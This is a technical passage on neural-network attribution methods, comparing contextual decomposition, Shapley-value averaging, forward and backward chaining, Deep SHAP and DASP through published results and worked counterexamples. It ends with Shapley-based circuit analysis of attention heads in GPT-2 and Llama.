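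Hsu and colleagues use the same phrase-first formula at softmax in their version for transformers. They tested it on a different task, finding the attention heads (separate attention mechanisms within a layer) that make a language model behave in a certain way. On three standard problems, the heads it selected agreed well with those researchers had found by hand, scoring 97% on average where guessing would score 50%. The method took seconds, while one of the two rival methods often took hours. Small sets of heads reproduced the full model's behaviour, although the hand-picked sets did better at the same size. A method can therefore rank components well without averaging, but ranking is easier than dividing an output accurately because only the order has to be right.

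### A comparison with known answers

The 2018 tests had no correct answers to compare with. Arras and colleagues created some by training LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. For addition, each number's score should rise in step with the number. For subtraction, the first number's score should rise with it and the second number's score should fall. They trained 50 networks on each problem and calculated the correlation between numbers and scores:

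| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100% | -100% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997% | 99.997% | -25.9% | -50.0% |
| Gradient times input | 99.96% | 99.95% | 97.9% | -98.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.0% | -69.0% |
| Relevance propagation | 99.995% | 99.995% | 98.5% | -99.3% |

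Contextual decomposition was the best method for addition and by far the worst of these four for subtraction. It also gave only about half the total credit to the two numbers that mattered, whereas relevance propagation gave them 99%. The results varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the first number.

Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates may make the division of their outputs inaccurate. Another possible cause is how the method assigns products. To subtract, the network must treat a number differently if another came before it, so the result depends on products of a gate set by one number and material from the other. The 2018 version puts these products in the remainder whichever number it is scoring, so neither number gets credit for them. The version of relevance propagation in the table credits each product entirely to the material.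 Jumelet and colleagues moved their generalised version in that direction, taking the idea from earlier work by Arras's group, but the comparison covered only the 2018 version.

On real text, contextual decomposition did much better. Arras and colleagues took an existing LSTM that sorts film reviews into five grades and removed up to three words from each sentence. They scored each method on a scale where removing random words gives 0 and removing words chosen by leave-one-out gives 100. When they removed the words that most supported a correct answer, contextual decomposition scored 92, relevance propagation 97 and gradient times input 66. For sentences the network had got wrong, they removed the words that counted most against the right answer, and the scores were 36, 49 and 31 respectively. Contextual decomposition therefore identifies influential words fairly reliably, even though it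 can fail on a problem that depends on order. It is also slower than relevance propagation, because it needs a separate pass through the network for each word.

### Does a phrase's score depend on its context?

Because the averaging formula includes the remainder, a phrase's part changes with the words around it. Saphra and Lopez call this weakness crucial for their measure, which relies on separating a phrase from its interactions. Jin and colleagues object for a similar reason, and instead average the phrase's effect over sampled contexts. Their tests used 20 samples, with up to ten neighbouring words replaced. One version of their method takes this average at every activation function within contextual decomposition. The other uses only the network's final output, and averages how much it changes when the phrase is blanked out in each sampled sentence.

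Jin and colleagues compared the methods on an LSTM and on BERT, a transformer from 2018. For words, they used the correlation with a linear model's coefficients, as in the 2018 test. For phrases, they used the correlation with human ratings of sentiment. The results on film reviews were as follows:

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the network only the phrase | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
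| Leave-one-out | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Sampling inside contextual decomposition | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sampling with blanked-out phrases | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Both sampling methods beat ordinary contextual decomposition, by a wide margin on BERT. The version that doesn't divide any unit's output did about as well as the other on the LSTM and better on BERT. The gain therefore seems to come from varying the context, and explaining it doesn't require a better rule for activation functions.

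In the first row, giving the LSTM the phrase with no context matched the linear model and the human ratings better than contextual decomposition did. It also did better for words in Yelp reviews, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.75 for decomposition, but worse on a task of identifying relations between people and organisations, with 0.58 against 0.65. Arras and colleagues' objection to such standards applies here too, since a linear model and a rating of an isolated phrase both favour methods that ignore context.

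### Has any test isolated the averaging?

No test on LSTMs has changed only the averaging and then measured accuracy. The tests above evaluate complete methods, on networks that are small and old by current standards. The supplement by Jumelet and colleagues changes only the orderings, but both versions it compares use averaging.

Jin and colleagues came closest to a direct test of the averaging. Their experiments also included the 2018 method of Singh, Murdoch and Yu, which drops the average and applies each activation function to the phrase's part alone. On film reviews, the LSTM's correlation for words fell from 0.62 with averaging to 0.25 without it, and for phrases from 0.47 to 0.19. On BERT, the unaveraged method had the higher correlations, 0.31 against 0.23 for words and 0.37 against 0.31 for phrases.

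The two methods also divide the biases differently, so these results may not mean that averaging suits LSTMs and the simpler rule suits transformers. If the simpler formula applies to sigmoid gates exactly as written, a phrase that contributed nothing to a gate would still be assigned 0.5 at every step, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero. That alone could explain the simpler rule's poor result on the LSTM, and subtracting the 0.5 first would make the test fairer.

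*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains the decisions of VMamba, an image-recognition network whose memory works somewhat like an LSTM's. At each step, VMamba multiplies the old memory by one factor and adds a product of three others, and all four depend on the input. *MambaLIFT* applies the averaging to these products, using the Shapley value to divide each one among its factors. With a reference of zero, for example, each factor in a product of three gets a third. At activation functions it uses the ratio rule. This is nearly the reverse of contextual decomposition, which averages at activation functions and assigns whole products to one side or the other.

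They judged the scores by replacing pixels in order of importance and watching how the network's output changed. When the replacement was a uniform colour, their method did better than MambaLRP, a form of relevance propagation that treats several of the factors as constants, but the advantage disappeared when they used a blurred copy of the image. They also varied one choice at a time on 1,000 images and found that dividing the products differently changed the maps. How the products are divided therefore matters in a modern recurrent network, but this test doesn't show which version is more accurate.

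## Do shares computed unit by unit give the Shapley values of a whole network?

In general they don't. The permutation-averaged shares are exact Shapley values for a single unit, but people usually want to know how much each input of a whole network, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to the output. The Shapley values for the whole network come from a different game, whose players are the network's inputs. A coalition's value is the change in the network's output when its members have their actual values and all other inputs stay at their baselines. Computing these Shapley values directly requires running the network on every combination of actual and baseline inputs. Chaining avoids this by dividing each unit's output separately and combining the results.

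### Forward and backward chaining

Forward chaining starts at the inputs and writes every quantity in the network as a sum of parts, one per input. Before a unit applies its nonlinear function, we add the incoming parts that belong to the same input, so the unit has one term per input. The averaging rule divides the unit's output among these terms, and the next layer receives the shares as its incoming parts. Contextual decomposition does this with two parts, the phrase and the remainder.

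Backward chaining starts at the output. Each hidden unit counts as one term of the units it feeds. As in DeepLIFT, dividing its share by the change in its value gives a multiplier. If an input x reaches the output z through hidden units h1, h2 and so on, then

multiplier of x for z = Σj (multiplier of x for hj) × (multiplier of hj for z),

and the share of x is this multiplier times the change in x. Shrikumar and colleagues call the formula the chain rule for multipliers, by analogy with the rule for slopes.

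Forward and backward chaining have different players at each unit. In forward chaining, a neuron with 4,096 inputs has only two players if we track a phrase and the remainder, so four values of f are enough to compute the shares. In backward chaining, we have to handle 4,096 players at the same neuron unless we group them or use a rule that takes less computation.

### Why the shares still add up

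At the start of forward chaining, the parts of each quantity sum to that quantity. Weighted sums preserve this property, and so does the averaging rule, as long as some part receives f(0). The parts of the final output therefore sum to that output.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that backward chaining gives the inputs shares that sum to the change in the output. The shares of the last hidden layer have this sum, and each hidden unit divides its whole share among its own terms, so the total stays the same at every earlier layer. Sarpong and Commey list this layer-by-layer conservation as an axiom and note that it implies completeness for the whole network. The proof works for any rule that is complete at each unit, so it can't show that the right inputs receive the credit.

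Backward chaining needs a convention for a unit whose value equals its baseline, because its multiplier is then zero divided by zero. Chen and colleagues set it to zero. With the ratio rule this usually loses nothing, since a ReLU that outputs zero gives its terms shares of zero anyway. With averaging it can lose information. If h = ReLU(a + b) with a = 1 and b = -2, and the output is h, the Shapley values are 0.5 and -0.5, but a multiplier of zero turns both into zero. Using the weight from h to the output as the multiplier would keep them.

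### A two-layer counterexample

Suppose h = ReLU(a + b) and z = ReLU(h + c), with a = 2, b = -1, c = -1 and baselines of zero. Then h is 1 and z is 0.

Averaged over the two orders, the share of h is 1.5 for a and -0.5 for b. At the second unit, h raises z by 1 if it comes before c and leaves z unchanged if it comes after, so h gets 0.5 and c gets -0.5. The multiplier of h is 0.5, so backward chaining gives 0.75 to a, -0.25 to b and -0.5 to c. Forward chaining passes the terms 1.5, -0.5 and -1 to the second unit and happens to give the same shares.

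For the true Shapley values, we need z for every combination of inputs. The last column shows what forward chaining uses in its place:

| Inputs present | h | z | ReLU of the chained parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of a is 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 = 1. b and c each have a Shapley value of -0.5.

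The last two columns differ only when a is present without b. In those two coalitions h would be 2, but the chained calculation uses 1.5, the average of a's effects on h in the two orders. This makes z too small by 0.5 in both. The share of a is therefore too low by 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share of b is too high by the same amount, because b's main effect is to lower h from 2, and the calculation starts that drop from 1.5. The share of c is correct because the error is the same with and without c. Backward chaining goes wrong in the same coalitions because it uses only the values 0 and 1 for h.

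Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values. Ordinary slopes can be multiplied because they describe a single point. A share, however, is an average over several jumps. Both the size of a's jump in h and the effect of that jump on z depend on which inputs are present. Multiplying the two averages ignores this shared dependence.

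### How wrong can chained shares be?

The error of 0.25 is small and the signs are right, but neither is guaranteed. In the table below, the first network is the one above with c changed to -0.5. The second has inputs a = 4 and b = -3 and outputs h - 2 × ReLU(h - 1), which rises until h reaches 1 and then falls.

| Network | Input | True Shapley value | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h + c) | a = 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
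| ReLU(h + c) | b = -1 | -0.5 | -0.25 | -0.375 |
| ReLU(h + c) | c = -0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| h - 2 × ReLU(h - 1) | a = 4 | -0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| h - 2 × ReLU(h - 1) | b = -3 | 1.5 | 0 | -1.5 |

In the second network h is 1, where the output peaks. Backward chaining uses only the rise in output as h goes from 0 to 1, so a's share is positive and b's is negative. But a alone would raise h to 4 and lower the output to -2, and adding b brings the output back up to 1. The backward shares have the wrong sign for both inputs, yet they still sum to the output of 1.

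Chaining is exact when the whole network is linear. Apart from the zero-multiplier problem, it is also exact when there is only one nonlinear layer, because the output is then a weighted sum of single units and Shapley values are additive. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, used this fact to build networks from small modules, usually with two to four inputs each, that output the exact Shapley values of their inputs instead of a single number. A shallow version sums the modules' outputs and so gives exact Shapley values for the whole model. A deep version feeds the shares into further modules, which is forward chaining built into the model. For the deep version, Wang and colleagues prove only that the shares add up and that an input at its baseline gets nothing. The design also limits what the networks can learn. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value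 feature attributions* (2022), the shallow networks predict less accurately than other deep models, and the deep ones do better but are still more restricted than standard networks.

### Forward chaining in software

The diagnnose library has a class called ShapleyTensor that implements forward chaining for existing models. A tensor is an array of numbers, and PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, runs a model as a series of operations on tensors. A ShapleyTensor stores an ordinary tensor and a list of parts that should sum to it. When the model applies an operation, the class computes the real result and its parts.

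Many operations need no averaging. The class adds two of these tensors part by part, and when multiplying by fixed weights, it multiplies each part separately. It adds constants to a chosen baseline part. For everything else, including activation functions and products of two decomposed quantities, it applies the Shapley formula with the tracked inputs as players. By default it goes through every combination, but if the user sets a number of samples, it draws random orderings instead. An optional check warns the user when the parts no longer sum to the whole.

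This splits products more evenly than contextual decomposition does. If an LSTM gate has a part from one word and the memory has a part from another, each word gets half of the product of those parts. A subclass, GCDTensor, has its own rule for products and inherits the rest.

With ten inputs, multiplying by fixed weights takes one multiplication per part, while exact Shapley values for the whole network would take 1,024 full runs. The class evaluates all 1,024 combinations only at operations where it averages. This takes little compute for activation functions but more in attention, where the model multiplies large decomposed tensors together.

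### Deep SHAP

Backward chaining is best known from Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on DeepLIFT in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define the multiplier of a component's input as the input's Shapley value within that component, divided by the difference between the input and its average value. They call the final step, from multiplier to share, a "linear approximation".

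Lundberg and Lee apply the Shapley formula to linear layers, to max pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers) and to activation functions with one input. The pre-activation is an activation function's only input, so it gets the whole change in output. The linear layer before it then divides this change in proportion to the terms, which is the ratio rule. Of these components, only max pooling requires averaging over orders. To illustrate the maximum, Lundberg and Lee describe three men who earn $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others got four and zero. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4, and only the first could have earned the last dollar, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. They asked 52 people to divide the money, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods they tested.

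Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, write that passing nonlinear attributions back linearly is "clearly an approximation", but it takes about as long as one backward pass and keeps the shares complete. Their 2021 paper extends the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose output goes into a set of decision trees. Any attribution method can be used for each model, as long as its shares are complete.

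Companies can use these shares to explain a combined prediction without revealing their models to each other. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another firm, and the score is 60 points above its baseline and has a share of 3 in the bank's decision. The bank sends that share to the firm, whose own analysis attributes 40 of the 60 points to payment history, so payment history gets 2 of the 3. In a simulation with a bank model, a fraud score and a credit score, Chen and colleagues masked the features with the largest shares and measured how the prediction changed. Deep SHAP did about as well as the best methods that analyse the full pipeline, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This shows that the features with large shares matter to the prediction, but not that the shares equal the pipeline's Shapley values.

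Chen and colleagues also corrected the baseline. The original Deep SHAP compared an input with the average input, whereas they compare it with many real examples and average the shares. For a ReLU with an input of 2 and examples at -1 and 1, the shares are 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, which is how far the output exceeds its average over the examples. Comparing with the average input, 0, would give 2. Averaging over examples does not remove the error from chaining. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and for finding hypotheses to check, and suggest slower methods with firmer guarantees, or simpler models, when the stakes are high.

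*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses Deep SHAP to find faulty neurons in a network, because sampling Shapley values for every neuron would take too long.

### Passing random coalitions through the network

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2019, directly estimates the Shapley values of the whole network. In a random ordering, a feature is equally likely to come after any number k of the others. For each feature and each k, DASP therefore estimates the network's average output over random coalitions of k other features, with and without the feature. The feature's share is the difference between these two averages, averaged over all values of k.

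In a first-layer unit, if the terms from the N other features have mean μ and variance σ², the sum of k randomly chosen terms has mean kμ and variance kσ²(N - k)/(N - 1). DASP treats this sum as normally distributed, as in the approximation for a single unit, and passes its mean and variance on. A linear layer multiplies means by its weights and variances by the squares of its weights. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, an exact formula gives the mean and variance of the output when the input is normal. DASP then treats the output as normal again and continues to the next layer.

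In the two-layer counterexample, suppose c joins when exactly one of a and b is present. The first unit's sum is then 2 or -1, with mean 0.5 and variance 2.25. DASP estimates the average of h as 0.88, while the true average is 1, the mean of 2 and 0. The estimate is rough because three inputs are too few for a normal approximation, but it does take into account that h can be larger than 1. Larger networks add another source of error, because DASP treats the units in a layer as independent even when they share inputs. There is no guarantee on the total error.

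With n features, DASP needs on the order of n² evaluations of the network instead of 2^n, and fewer if it tries only some values of k. Each evaluation takes about twice as much computation as a normal run because DASP tracks both means and variances.

Ancona and colleagues tested how closely several methods matched the Shapley values, measuring typical error size and agreement in ranking. Their first network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features: age, sex and 16 voice measurements. They could calculate exact Shapley values for 100 samples, using 262,144 evaluations for each. DASP had smaller errors than DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, even with only a few values of k. Sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but needed many more evaluations.

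Exact values were infeasible to compute for the other two tests, so Ancona and colleagues ran ordinary sampling until the estimates converged. This took about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 DNA sequences of 200 letters. On these sequences, DeepLIFT, with the mixture of rules its inventors recommend for this task, came closest to the sampled values of the backward-pass methods, ahead of integrated gradients but behind DASP. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, DASP was again clearly closer than both. The DNA result gives some support to averaging even when it is chained, because the recommended mixture uses the RevealCancel rule in the layer that combines the evidence. However, the result comes from one small network, and the mixture was designed for that task.

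These networks were small, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reports that DASP handles fewer types of layer than DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP. The 2026 method of Boetius and colleagues could give exact Shapley values for some networks with few features, which would let researchers measure the error from chaining directly.

### Same function, different shares

Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still calculate it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call a method implementation invariant if it always gives such networks the same attributions. The Shapley values of a whole network meet this condition because they depend only on its outputs. Chained shares don't. For any a, b and c,

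ReLU(ReLU(a + b) + c) = ReLU(c) + ReLU(a + b - ReLU(-c)),

because both sides equal the largest of 0, c and a + b + c. The left side is the counterexample, where chaining gives 0.75, -0.25 and -0.5. On the right side, a and b go straight into the last unit without being combined first. Chaining there gives 1, -0.5 and -0.5, the true Shapley values.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue against DeepLIFT and relevance propagation using another pair of networks, ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2)). With x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and a baseline of zero, both output 1. The ratio rule gives shares of 1.5 and -0.5 in the first network but 2 and -1 in the second. Averaging gives 1.5 and -0.5 in both if the biases are present from the start, because every hidden unit depends on only one input. This pair is therefore evidence against the ratio rule but not against averaging, which fails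 only when a hidden unit mixes inputs.

They explain the failure by saying that the chain rule breaks down for slopes measured over finite steps. The formula they give for this is true when each quantity depends only on the one before it, because the middle step cancels. The problem arises when several quantities feed into one unit.

Even the way a programmer splits a function into operations can change the shares. For the terms 2 and -0.5, averaging over Llama's SiLU function as one operation gives shares of 1.588 and -0.362. If the code computes sigmoid(z) and then multiplies it by z, a ShapleyTensor with a separate baseline part gives 1.125 and -0.274 and assigns the remaining 0.375 to the baseline.

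Deliberately changing a network can distort the shares much more. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a version of the image-recognition network VGG19 in which parts of the image are disconnected from the output. Adding two neurons that collect signals from those parts, and whose effects cancel in the next layer, leaves the output unchanged. But a version of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions then moves nearly all the credit to the disconnected parts. If a ReLU unit receives a real signal of 1 along with 10 and -10 from the added neurons, that rule gives 10/11 of the credit to the disconnected parts. Backward chaining with averaging gives them 1/6. Forward chaining gives them nothing, because it adds the 10 and the -10 before averaging.

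Dependence on the implementation is a fault for some questions but not others. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can reach either of two equivalent networks by chance, so an explanation of the output shouldn't depend on which one it reached. This is convincing if we want to know which words or pixels mattered. A researcher who wants to know how a particular network works has good reason to want different answers for different mechanisms, but even they wouldn't want the answer to depend on whether a programmer wrote SiLU as one operation or two.

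### Averaging over a few internal parts

Shapley values for a network's internal parts can be computed without chaining if the game covers the whole network. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the players are neurons, and a coalition's value is the network's performance, or its full output, when only those neurons are present. For a network that generates faces, each neuron's share is a set of images. This method measures what the neurons do in the complete system, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added neuron.

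The calculation stays small when it covers only a few parts of one component. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divide the contribution of an attention head in a transformer among its three inputs. The query expresses what the current position is looking for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values carry the information that the head copies. The baseline comes from a second prompt, which might be "The capital of Italy is" if the first is "The capital of France is". Each input can come from either prompt, so they run the head on all eight combinations and measure how far its output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. The Shapley formula then gives exact shares for the query, keys and values.

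GPT-2 Small should continue sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to" with "Mary". On these sentences, the query had the largest share in heads that help to output the name, and the keys had the largest share in heads that route information to those heads.

Saurez and colleagues score earlier parts of the model by working back from the last layer, multiplying these shares by the fraction of each input that comes from each earlier component. This is backward chaining again, so the scores of earlier components aren't Shapley values of the whole model, even though the division within each head is exact. They compared the resulting circuits with those from two gradient-based methods in four small language models, measuring how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. On the sentences about names, their method's distance was 0.06 in GPT-2 Small,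 against 0.03 for both other methods, and 0.02 in Llama 3.2 1B, against 0.02 and 0.01. The comparison tests the method as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Shapley shares work better here than giving the query, keys and values equal weight.
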